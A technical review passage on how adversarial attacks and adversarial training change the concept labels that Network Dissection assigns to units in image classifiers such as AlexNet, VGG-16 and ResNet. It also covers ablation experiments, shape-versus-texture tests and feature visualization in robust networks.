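A unit labeled "dog" based on ordinary photographs should still respond to pictures of dogs that an attacker has altered. In standard networks, many units do not. Adversarial training helps, but in one of the three architectures tested, it helps much less for objects than for textures.

### How attacks affect labelled units

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made ten adversarial examples from each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each targeting one of the ten classes that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together rated least likely. They looked at the images that activated each unit most. Unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 responds to bird heads in ordinary images. When the images are attacked, it responds to various objects, most of which the network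 now classifies as birds, but it is not active on pictures of real birds.

Dong and colleagues conclude that such units do not truly detect objects and only respond to patches associated with a particular output class. This goes further than the evidence. The attack can fool the unit, but the unit may still detect bird heads reliably in unaltered photographs.

Attacks that change a network's answer seem to work largely through units with concept labels. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, altered a photograph of a ski resort so that a VGG-16 trained to recognize places classified it as a bedroom. The four units that matter most for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and all four became less active. Units that detect beds, sofas and people's heads became more active in parts of the image that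 contain none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were the few that matter most to the original class or to the attacker's target class.

An attacker can also target a unit's label directly by altering the images used for labelling, as Srivastava and colleagues did. One unit in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 was labelled "bus". Changing fewer than 5% of the Broden images by up to 2/255 reduced its IoU for "bus" to 0.10. At 3/255 its label became "bed", with an IoU of 0.17. Because 0.17 is far above the usual cutoff of 0.04, the unit counts as a concept detector both before and after the attack. The number of detectors found on attacked images can therefore stay the same even when the labels have changed completely.

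### A training loss that keeps features in place

A later and shorter paper under the same title tested whether training can make the labels more reliable. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet to minimize the average, over the training images, of

$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x^{*}, y) + \beta\, d\big(\phi_\theta(x),\, \phi_\theta(x^{*})\big)$$

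Here *x* is an ordinary image, *y* its correct label and *x*\* an adversarial example made from it.

- The first term is the usual loss on the ordinary image.
- The second is the loss on the attacked image. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two.
- The third, which the paper calls the consistent loss, compares the network's internal features for the two images. φ stands for the activations of a chosen layer and *d* for a measure of distance, so this term is zero when the attack leaves those activations unchanged. The weight β sets how much it counts.

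Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives standard training. Setting both to zero gives adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it, except that the attack here is the one-step fast gradient sign method.

The first two terms concern only the network's final answer. A network could give the right answer on an attacked image even though the activations of its inner layers had changed a great deal, so the third term penalizes such changes directly.

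Ideally, the method would use two adversarial examples per image, one that raises the loss as much as possible and one that moves the features as far as possible. To save computation, Dong and colleagues make only the first and use it for both purposes. The networks therefore never train against an attack aimed at the features, like the one that turned a bus unit into a bed unit.

### Counts on ordinary and attacked images

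Dong and colleagues then ran Network Dissection on each network twice, first with ordinary Broden images and then with attacked ones. They made the attacked images with the iterative least-likely-class method, described in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). This method finds the class to which the network gives the lowest probability and changes the image in many small steps that make that class more likely. It does not require the correct class, so it works on Broden images, which do not come with ImageNet labels.

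The table gives the percentage of units in the last convolutional layer that match a concept. The totals are sums over Broden's six categories.

| | All concepts, ordinary | All concepts, attacked | Textures, ordinary | Textures, attacked | Objects, ordinary | Objects, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 38.7 | 28.6 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 10.2 |
| AlexNet, robust | 42.2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
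| VGG-16, standard | 62.4 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 34.6 | 6.4 |
| VGG-16, robust | 64.6 | 40.3 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| ResNet-18, standard | 57.5 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 33.8 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-18, robust | 69.8 | 26.7 | 21.3 | 15.0 | 33.8 | 6.8 |

On ordinary images, the robust networks have more labelled units in all three architectures. The totals are well below 100%, so weak matches evidently did not count. Most of the increase comes from textures. In AlexNet and VGG-16, texture units increased by more than the total did, so the other categories together lost units.

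The rise in textures agrees with the shift that Chen and colleagues found, but two other results do not. One is that color units did not become common, making up at most 0.4% of the layer in every network (one unit in AlexNet). This adds to the suspicion that many of the color labels in Chen and colleagues' robust networks were weak matches that a cutoff would have removed. The comparison is loose, though, because the training methods differ and Chen and colleagues counted units in many layers.

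The other disagreement is about the share of units that detect objects. In ResNet-18, this share stayed the same after robust training, although accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 66.3% to 54.0%. A network can evidently lose this much accuracy and keep its object detectors, which weakens the idea that lower accuracy alone explains why other robust networks have fewer of them.

Attacks reduce the number of labelled units in the standard VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to about a fifth of the number on ordinary images, and in the standard AlexNet to about three quarters. Robust training raises these proportions to 83% for AlexNet, 62% for VGG-16 and 38% for ResNet-18, with the largest increase in VGG-16.

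The result for the robust ResNet-18 is less encouraging when object units are counted separately from the total. Under attack, they fall from 33.8% to 6.8% of the layer's 512 units (from 173 to 35), close to the standard network's 6.1% (31). Textures account for nearly three quarters of the robust network's advantage on attacked images. In VGG-16, by contrast, robust training preserved both object and texture labels, and the robust network has almost three times as many object units under attack as the standard one.

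These counts do not show whether each unit kept the same label. A unit whose label changed from "dog" to "sofa" would still count toward the total for attacked images, so the share of units that kept their original label could be lower than the table implies.

There is also no control with random noise, which can change labels too. In Srivastava and colleagues' VGG-16, one kind of noise changed up to 42% of the labels in the last convolutional layer. Some of the losses in the table may therefore come from disturbing the images in general rather than from the attack specifically. Relabelling the units using images with random changes of the same size would show how much the attack itself contributes.

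### The strength of the attacks

The robust networks in this comparison still misclassify most attacked images. Dong and colleagues tested them with the same one-step attack used in training, changing each pixel by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The robust networks classified between 17% and 28% of these images correctly, and the standard ones between 4% and 9%. Later work on ImageNet often uses a limit four times as large, 4/255.

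Success against a one-step attack can also be misleading, as it was in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on one-step attacks and compared it with a standard one at an attack limit of 4.

| Accuracy at a limit of 4/255 | Standard | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 27.2% | 74.0% |
| Iterative least-likely-class attack | 5.5% | 7.5% |

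The adversarial training made the network almost immune to the attack used in training but barely helped against the iterative attack, which Dong and colleagues used on Broden.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain how this can happen. A one-step attack follows the gradient at the original image and relies on the loss continuing to rise in that direction. Training can lower the loss on such attacks by making the network robust, or by bending the loss surface so sharply around each image that the gradient no longer points toward a harmful change. In the second case, the attack fails even though harmful changes still exist nearby. In the Inception v3 network of Kurakin and colleagues, the directions found by one-step and multi-step attacks had a cosine similarity of only 0.02, compared with 0.13 in a standard network.

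*Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that one-step training can work with the right starting point and step size, but that other choices lead to "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly drops to zero. Dong and colleagues report no multi-step accuracy for their 2019 networks, so it is unclear which outcome they got.

In the Broden counts, the robust networks kept more labels under an iterative attack, which is some evidence that the training did more than defeat one-step attacks. How much more is hard to judge because Dong and colleagues do not state how large a change they allowed on the images. The loss of object units in ResNet-18 could mean that its robustness did not extend to multi-step attacks, or that object labels are fragile even in a network that resists them. Repeating the count on networks trained with multi-step attacks would help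 decide between these explanations.

### Separating the added loss from adversarial training

The third term in the training loss makes the results harder to interpret. It rewards a network for having the same features on attacked and ordinary images, and the Broden count then measures whether those features still match the same kinds of concepts. One would expect this term to produce an improvement even if adversarial training alone had no effect. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train the same networks with β set to zero and label them again.

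The longer 2017 version also lacks this control, because every retrained network in it has the added term. It contains no Broden counts either. It does give the settings that the 2019 paper leaves out, with α = 0.5, β = 0.1, and *d* as the squared L2 distance between activations in the last convolutional layer. It also uses a stronger attack in training, with ten steps toward a chosen wrong class.

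The 2017 version does show that the combined method stabilizes the layer as a whole. Dong and colleagues measured how far the features of an attacked image lie from those of ordinary images of its true class, relative to the usual distance between images of that class. A value of 1 means the attacked image is no more unusual than a typical member of the class. The standard networks averaged 1.07 for AlexNet, 1.26 for VGG-16 and 1.34 for ResNet-18. After retraining, all three averages were between 0.98 and 0.99.

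This test was probably too easy for the retrained networks, because Dong and colleagues had designed the attacked images to fool the standard ones. The retrained networks were 41% to 46% accurate on these images. A one-step attack that used each network's own gradients and changed pixel values by at most 5 on the 0-to-255 scale reduced accuracy to 3.8% for AlexNet, 10.2% for VGG-16 and 3.6% for ResNet-18. So even the networks trained with ten-step attacks were easy to fool with changes that later robust networks are expected to withstand.

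Neither version can therefore say how much adversarial training by itself protects concept labels. The 2019 counts are best read as results for one particular combination of a weak attack and a loss that holds features in place. (Both versions also score how closely related the things that activate a unit are, which is a different property from matching a Broden concept.)

### The units that attacks change most

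If attacks mainly work through concept detectors, one would expect robust training to change those units more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, tested the first half of this idea in ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. They used projected gradient descent to make adversarial examples from Broden images and computed the sensitivity of each unit *k* as

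$$v(k) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|M_k(x) - M_k(x')\big\|_2$$

Here *M* is the unit's active region, as in Network Dissection, and the average is over pairs of an ordinary image *x* and its attacked version *x′*. The value is high when an attack moves many pixels into or out of this region. Because the measure uses the active region and not the raw activations, large activations alone do not give a unit a high score.

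They then took the *N* most sensitive units in a layer, with *N* from 10 to 100, and added up how well these units match Broden's concepts. They compared this sum with the sums for random sets of *N* units from the same layer. In most cases, fewer than 5% of the random sets scored as high. The link between sensitivity and concept match was strongest in the two deepest layers tested and clearer for larger *N*. Most of the 100 most sensitive units counted as concept detectors at the usual cutoff of 0.04. Many of those in the deep layers detected objects and parts, while those in the early layers mostly detected colors and textures.

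For this test, Xu and colleagues scored each unit by its average IoU over all concepts, not by its best match. A polysemantic unit that overlaps moderately with several concepts can therefore score as well as a unit that matches one concept closely. The test shows that sensitive units tend to overlap with Broden's concepts, but this does not show that they are monosemantic. Xu and colleagues also do not report how many detectors there are among 100 random units, so it is unclear how unusual the number among the top 100 is.

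The changes in individual images resemble those in the ski resort example. When an attack made the network classify an airliner as a seashore, units for airplanes became less active and units for beaches more active. A unit for the color blue responded to both the original and the attacked image, perhaps because the sky around an airplane and the sea are both blue.

Xu and colleagues also switched off ten units in the last convolutional layer that were both sensitive and labelled with a concept. They measured accuracy on ordinary images and on 1,000 images attacked with 10 or 100 steps.

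| Units switched off | Ordinary images | 10-step attack | 100-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| Ten random units | 77.0% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
| Ten sensitive concept detectors | 75.9% | 60.1% | 33.6% |

Switching off ten of the layer's 2,048 units roughly doubled accuracy under the longer attack and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about two percentage points. This result is stronger evidence that some concept detectors help attacks succeed than the correlation is. But the attack seems to have been mild, since an undefended network still had 15.7% accuracy after 100 steps. The experiment also included no comparison with sensitive units that lack a label, so sensitivity alone might explain the benefit.

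Xu and colleagues studied only a standard network, so applying their result to robust training is an inference. If concept detectors in the deep layers contribute most to a network's errors on attacked images, adversarial training should put the most pressure on them to change. A dog unit could keep its label by coming to rely on cues that a small attack cannot alter. Or the network could stop using the unit for dogs, and the unit would lose its label or gain another. The first outcome would fit the object units that survived attacks in the robust VGG-16, and the second would fit the loss of object units that Chen and colleagues found.

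Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) provide evidence for part of this account in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR10 using an equal mix of ordinary images and images attacked in ten steps. In the layers they examined, attacks changed unit activations much less in this robust network than in a standard one. With attacks limited to 8/255, the average change in the most sensitive units of the last convolutional layer was 1.88 times the size of the original activation in the standard network and 0.66 times in the robust one.

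The sensitive units also mattered for unaltered images. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of units in the standard network to about 70% of normal, accuracy on these images collapsed. Doing the same to an equal number of other units had little effect. Part of this difference may arise because they ranked units by the absolute change in activation, which favors units with large outputs.

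Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced sensitivity throughout the layers they examined, but they did not give the units concept labels, so their results do not show that it changes concept detectors in particular. A more direct test would continue training a standard network on adversarial examples and label each unit before and after. If the inference is right, the units most sensitive at the start should change labels most often, or their labels should become the most stable under attack.

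Individual units may not be the best place to look for these changes. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on five standard ImageNet networks by looking at directions that combine many units. They found that attacks altered deep layers far more than early ones. In the last layers tested of ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the cosine similarity between the activations for an image and for its attacked version fell to nearly 0.2 under two of the attacks. They also broke the changes in activation down into a few directions, which depended mostly on the attacker's target class, whatever the original image showed. An attack toward "banana" therefore pushes many units at once in much the same direction, and a label on any one of them captures only part of that change.

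## Removing labelled units to see what they do

Robust networks have more texture units than standard networks, yet they seem to rely less on texture. When Chen and colleagues showed networks images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the robust networks followed the shape about 67% of the time and the standard ones about 25%. We would expect robust networks to follow texture more often if texture units served only to recognize textures. To see what the units contribute, Chen and colleagues switched them off one at a time (ablation) and recorded which answers changed.

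### Images whose shape and texture conflict

Geirhos and colleagues created these images in 2019 with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image shows the outline of a cat covered in elephant skin. The set contains 1,280 images in 16 classes. Chen and colleagues left out the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same class and averaged each network's 1,000 class probabilities into the 16 classes. For the elephant-skinned cat, "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. They ignored images that received any other answer, which left between 669 and 877 images per network.

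The first row of the table gives the share of the remaining answers that followed shape. The other rows give results for ordinary photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly before Chen and colleagues altered them. Each cell gives the standard network's result first and the robust network's second.

| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict images, share following shape | 26.4% → 65.3% | 25.1% → 65.6% | 22.2% → 70.4% |
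| Accuracy with image pieces shuffled | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
| Accuracy with surfaces restyled | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Accuracy in pure black and white | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports that people follow shape in about 96% of cases. Among the 48 versions of ResNet-50 it compares, those that followed shape more were less accurate on ordinary images. Part of the shift toward shape in robust networks may therefore accompany their loss of accuracy.

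The share in the first row can also rise without any improvement in recognizing shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The other rows help check for this. Shuffling the pieces of an image, which destroys its shape but keeps much of its texture, hurts the robust networks more. The robust networks also recognize more silhouettes, which have no texture. Chen and colleagues write that the robust networks did better on all three kinds of image without normal texture, but the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse on restyled images.

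Kim and colleagues got a different result with new images that show either a shape or a texture, but not both. They scored each network by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct class in the network's list of guesses. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.564 for shape and 0.569 for texture. A robust one, trained at an L2 limit of 3, scored 0.496 and 0.501. Adversarial training lowered both scores by the same amount, so the balance between them did not change. Across twelve robust ResNet-50s, the balance did not shift significantly toward shape.

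The two results can both be right. A network may recognize shapes and textures equally well when it sees them separately and still follow the shape when they conflict. Chen and colleagues also used only photographs that both networks could classify, which removes much of the effect of the robust network's lower accuracy, while Kim and colleagues did not. (Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to leave the balance unchanged and counted the agreement in favor of their new test, so that agreement is weak evidence that the test is the better one.)

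Researchers also disagree about whether standard networks rely mainly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the conflict images spread texture over the background as well as the object, which favors texture answers. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture but only 28% when they shuffled small patches, which destroys local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that the two operations may remove different amounts of useful information. When they matched blurring and warping by estimated damage to the differences between classes, five standard convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that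 these networks do rely more on texture.

These disputes make it uncertain how strongly each kind of network depends on texture. But the difference between robust and standard networks on conflict images is large and consistent, and it still needs an explanation in terms of units.

### Switching off one unit at a time

Chen and colleagues set one unit's output to zero, ran the conflict images again, and restored the unit before testing the next. A unit's shape score is the number of images that the network had classified by shape but classified differently with the unit's output at zero. Its texture score is the same count for images that the network had classified by texture. Chen and colleagues describe three units in detail.

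| Unit | Label | IoU | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet, conv4, unit 19 | spiralled | 0.057 | 18 | 22 |
| Standard AlexNet, conv5, unit 221 | cobwebbed | 0.054 | 3 | 17 |
| Robust AlexNet, conv5, unit 110 | banded | 0.041 | 17 | 19 |

Unit 19 responds to circular patterns, including car wheels and clocks. For example, the network classifies an image with the shape of a clock and the texture of a bicycle as a clock, but not when the unit is removed. The unit also helps the network classify some images by texture, such as reddish cars, birds and chairs. Unit 221 mostly helps the network recognize animals by their fur, although its label refers to cobwebs. In the robust network, unit 110 helps with recognizing knives and bottles by both shape and texture.

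On average, switching off a texture unit in the standard AlexNet changes nearly twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, it changes about as many of each. Chen and colleagues conclude that the robust network's units detect simple patterns useful for recognizing both textures and shapes. This would resolve the puzzle, because a robust network could use its many texture units to recognize shapes.

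But the averages are hard to interpret because the networks start with different numbers of shape and texture answers. The standard AlexNet gives about 2.8 texture answers for every shape answer. If switching off a unit changed answers at random, the texture score would be 2.8 times the shape score. The observed ratio is below 2, so relative to the number of answers of each type, the standard network's texture units matter somewhat more for shape. The robust network gives about 1.9 shape answers for every texture answer, so equal scores mean that a texture answer is 1.9 times as likely to change as a shape answer. This correction reverses the comparison between the networks.

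The correction may mislead, because a network may be less confident in the kind of answer it gives less often, which would make those answers easier to overturn whichever unit is removed. Chen and colleagues' figures for other categories suggest that something like this affects the averages. Object and color units in the standard AlexNet also have higher texture scores, and those in the robust AlexNet are also about balanced. The averages seem to depend more on which network a unit belongs to than on whether it has a texture label.

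The comparison between units 19 and 221 avoids this problem because they belong to the same network. Both have texture labels with nearly the same IoU, but switching off unit 19 changes 18 shape answers, while switching off unit 221 changes 3. So a texture label does not show whether the network uses a unit for texture, shape or both. Three chosen examples don't show how common each kind of unit is.

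### How a shape detector can get a texture or color label

Broden has no labels for lines, outlines or silhouettes, so a unit that detects one of these may get a texture or color label instead. Similar mismatches appear in the examples Bau and colleagues published in 2017. Network Dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people wrote "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people wrote "windows".

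This kind of error is likely for textures, because the score for "striped" uses only images with a texture label, and those labels cover whole images. Suppose a unit detects the sides of bottles by responding to long vertical edges. It is active on 5% of the area of striped images and on 0.2% of the area of images of the other 46 textures. If every texture has the same number of images, the IoU for "striped" is 0.05 / (1 + 46 × 0.002), or about 0.046, which is above the usual threshold of 0.04. The unit's activity on bottles does not affect the score, because the photographs of bottles have no texture label.

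The label "bottle" has no such advantage, because the unit is also active along the edges of many other objects, which lowers its IoU for "bottle". Its activity also covers only the sides of each bottle, while the labelled region includes the inside. A unit that is useful for recognizing bottles by shape can therefore match "striped" much better than "bottle". This may be why unit 110 is labelled "banded" although it helps the network recognize knives and bottles.

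Color labels can arise in a similar way, especially without an IoU cutoff. Suppose a unit follows dark outlines, so that half of its active pixels are black. If black covers 9% of all pixels and the unit is active on 0.5%, the IoU for "black" is about 0.027. If 2% of the unit's active pixels lie on bottles, which cover 0.1% of all pixels, the IoU for "bottle" is about 0.017. The unit gets the label "black" even though it responds to outlines. With a cutoff of 0.04, it would get no label.

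Some units do detect parts of outlines. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested single units of AlexNet as a physiologist would test neurons. Many responded to a particular curvature of an object's boundary wherever it appeared in the image, much like neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex. None of Broden's six categories covers boundary curvature.

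If robust networks have more units of this kind, Broden's lack of labels for outlines and silhouettes would explain why these networks have more texture and color labels even though they rely on shape more often. Nobody has yet shown that they do have more of these units. Researchers could test the idea by adding outlines and silhouettes to Broden and labelling both networks again, or by showing Pospisil and colleagues' test shapes to robust networks.

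### Other objections to the labels

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben sets two conditions for a unit to represent a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the unit must alter how the concept contributes to the network's predictions. Network Dissection tests only the first condition, and Freiesleben argues that it does so weakly. Even the best examples overlap with their concepts by only about 30%, and the cutoff for a match is just 4%. In ResNet, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while as many as 37 units match "airplane".

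A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector, however. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau and colleagues describe an airplane unit with an IoU of 0.09. They used it to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes by checking whether its highest activation in an image exceeded a fixed value. This was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. IoU measures how well a unit outlines an object, so a unit that responds to only a small part of each airplane may have a low IoU and still detect airplanes reliably.

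Keeping only the best label per unit can also hide what the unit contributes. The label "spiralled" fairly describes some of what activates unit 19, but it omits the wheels and clocks that explain the unit's effect on shape answers.

The number of labelled units also depends on training choices that have little to do with what a network can recognize. Batch normalization, for example, lowered the count in Bau and colleagues' AlexNet. They suggest that it lets a network rotate its axes more easily during training, so that concepts no longer line up with single units. Dropout can have a similar effect. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained an AlexNet with half of its conv5 units switched off at random at each step. This lowered accuracy by 2% and the number of labelled units in the layer by much more.

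That experiment also gives some support to the label counts. In the network trained with dropout, removing any single conv5 unit did much less damage to individual classes than in the ordinary network. The dropout network had fewer labels because it had spread its information over many units, so the count reflected a real change in organization. Adversarial training could have a similar effect.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

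Freiesleben's second condition requires ablation. Early results were discouraging, because removing units that respond strongly to one class lowered a network's overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this but also measured accuracy on each class separately. They took an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene and removed a conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 percentage points and on youth hostels by 23. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

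For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 per-class losses will look big partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with random directions that mix many units. Removing one of these directions did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a single unit.

The labels also carried some information about each unit's role. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU scores for all the concepts, which class would be harmed most by removing that unit. In networks not used in its training, it chose the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of units. But a unit's label is far from a complete guide to its importance. Many highly selective units were unimportant, and *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that discusses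 these results, describes the correlation between a unit's selectivity for a class and the damage from removing it as relatively weak, at about 0.22.

Bau and colleagues (2020) removed units from a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of that scene in training images. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on new images. The middle column of the table shows how accurately the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

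| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network can recognize ski resorts almost as well with only 20 of the layer's 512 units as with all of them, and removing those 20 lowers its accuracy almost to chance. The four most important are the snow, mountain, house and tree units that became less active when the ski resort photograph was attacked. Across scenes, removing the 20 most important units for each scene lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

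This is strong evidence against the claim that single units have no particular function. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their importance and looked at the labels afterwards. They did find that units important to many scenes match concepts better than units important to one scene or none. But the experiment measures how well the network recognizes scenes, not concepts. Removing the snow unit makes the network worse at recognizing ski resorts, which doesn't prove that it has become worse at recognizing snow.

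In the same study, Bau and colleagues tested labels more directly, using a network that generates pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 units that best matched "tree", the area covered by trees in the pictures fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in walls that trees had hidden. In this case the label correctly predicted what would disappear, though nearly half of the tree area remained.

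Freiesleben finds the single-unit results in classifiers unconvincing and expects that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would do little harm to its recognition of airplanes. The ski resort results make this less plausible, since they show that removing several units together can do great damage. But the prediction is about units chosen by label, and the ski resort experiment did not use units chosen that way. Even a successful test would not show how the network uses the concept of an airplane, since ablation can determine only whether a network uses a concept, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes.

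### Robust networks

Nobody appears to have repeated Bau and colleagues' scene experiment on a robust network. Chen and colleagues came closest in how they used labels, but they removed one unit at a time and counted how many answers changed on conflict images, rather than measuring accuracy on each class of ordinary photographs.

Suri and Evans (2020) had a different aim in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*. They measured how much directly changing one unit's output affects the network's answer, in both standard and robust networks. Attacks that targeted a single sensitive unit found adversarial examples almost as effectively as attacks on the whole network. This shows that a single unit can have a large effect, but not that the effect matches a concept label.

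Repeating the scene experiment on a robust network would help explain why networks lose object units under adversarial training. If removing about 20 units still eliminates most of the network's ability to recognize dogs, but those units have labels such as "striped" or "brown", the labels are probably at fault. If no small group of units matters much for recognizing dogs, that ability is spread over the layer, as it was in the AlexNet trained with dropout. To test the labels themselves, researchers would also need to remove units with a given label and compare the drop in accuracy with that from removing equally active units with other labels. The networks compared should be about equally accurate on the classes tested, because a network that already recognizes dogs poorly has less accuracy to lose.

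## Feature visualizations and tests with human observers

Researchers can also study a unit by synthesizing an image that activates it strongly, a technique called feature visualization. Images from robust networks are much easier to recognize than those from standard networks, and they are the main evidence that adversarial training gives networks cleaner, more human-like features. This seems to conflict with the lower counts of object detectors. But a clear image does not establish that a unit matches a concept. In a large test with human observers, synthesized images helped people more when the network was robust. Photographs helped even more, and with photographs the robust network had no clear advantage.

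### The case for cleaner features

A small L2 change to a photograph of a dog makes no difference to a person, and adversarial training forces a network to be insensitive to such changes too. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) reason in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that a robust network therefore shares more of the invariances of human vision, which should encourage it to use features that people use. They compare adversarial training to convolutional layers, which researchers introduced to make networks invariant to where an object appears in the image.

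*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, concludes that robust networks should also be easier to interpret. One sign is that the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels resembles what people see in the image much more closely in robust networks than in standard ones. Networks made robust by methods other than adversarial training show the same effect. The review adds that confirming the link between robustness and interpretability would take extensive experiments with human observers.

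The argument has a gap, because a network can be insensitive to changes that people ignore and still not represent the objects they see. For example, a network that responded only to the average color of an image would be very hard to fool with small changes, but it would have no concept of a dog. Invariance to small changes therefore rules out some features that people don't use, but it does not favor objects over colors.

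### How feature visualization works

The method starts from random noise or an ordinary photograph. At each step, a program computes how a change in each pixel value would affect the unit's activation, then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

$$x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \eta\,\nabla_x R_i(x^{t})$$

Here $R_i$ is the activation of unit *i* and η is the step size. After many steps the image activates the unit strongly, and researchers try to see what the image shows.

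This is almost the same procedure as the attack that Mądry and colleagues use in training, except that it raises a unit's activation instead of the loss. That explains why it works badly on standard networks. Many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large increase in activation without producing anything recognizable. Engstrom and colleagues found that the resulting images often still resembled the starting image, and any visible changes tended to be abstract patterns.

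In a robust network, small changes have much less effect, so the program has to alter the image visibly. It is less obvious why the alterations should resemble real things, because adversarial training only constrains the network within a small distance ε of the training images, and feature visualization moves much farther away. Engstrom and colleagues observe that the benefits extend far beyond ε, but they do not derive this from the training method. Adversarial training also penalizes errors in the final answer, not changes in individual units, so its effect on a unit should be most direct in the layer just before the answer, which is the layer Engstrom and colleagues study.

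For standard networks, the usual remedy is regularization, which adds constraints that favor natural-looking images. For example, the program may randomly shift and rotate the image between steps, so that only patterns that survive these movements build up. Engstrom and colleagues object that regularization makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the constraints. They also argue that it does not solve the problem in the last layers. They quote the developers of a well-known visualization method, who wrote that the neurons in one such layer of GoogLeNet "do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful semantic ideas".

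### Images from robust networks

Engstrom and colleagues trained standard and robust ResNet-50s, using L2 attacks for the robust ones. Most of their examples come from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. They report nearly identical results for the full ImageNet. They visualized the network's penultimate layer, where each value is one unit's activation map averaged over the whole image.

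The robust network produced recognizable patterns without regularization. A given unit produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images, including random noise. The patterns also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, which suggests that they are not just products of the synthesis. Starting from a photograph, the program could add a unit's pattern and stop as soon as that unit was the most active in the layer. In two examples, this added what the paper calls "stripes" and "red limbs" without destroying the photographs' original content.

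Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether regularization would close the gap. They made regularized images from a standard VGG-16, which they had found to give the best-looking results among modern standard architectures. These images were clearer than unregularized ones from the standard ResNet-50, but still much harder to recognize than those from the robust network. The comparison is between different architectures and depends on the researchers' judgment of the images.

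Representation inversion, another experiment, tests the whole layer. It changes one image until the layer's activations match those for a second, target image. In a standard network, the activations can match almost exactly while the first image still looks unchanged. In a robust network, the altered image resembles the target, even when the target belongs to a class absent from training. With a limit on the size of the change, the robust network's activations did not closely match the target's until the limit was far larger than the ε used in training.

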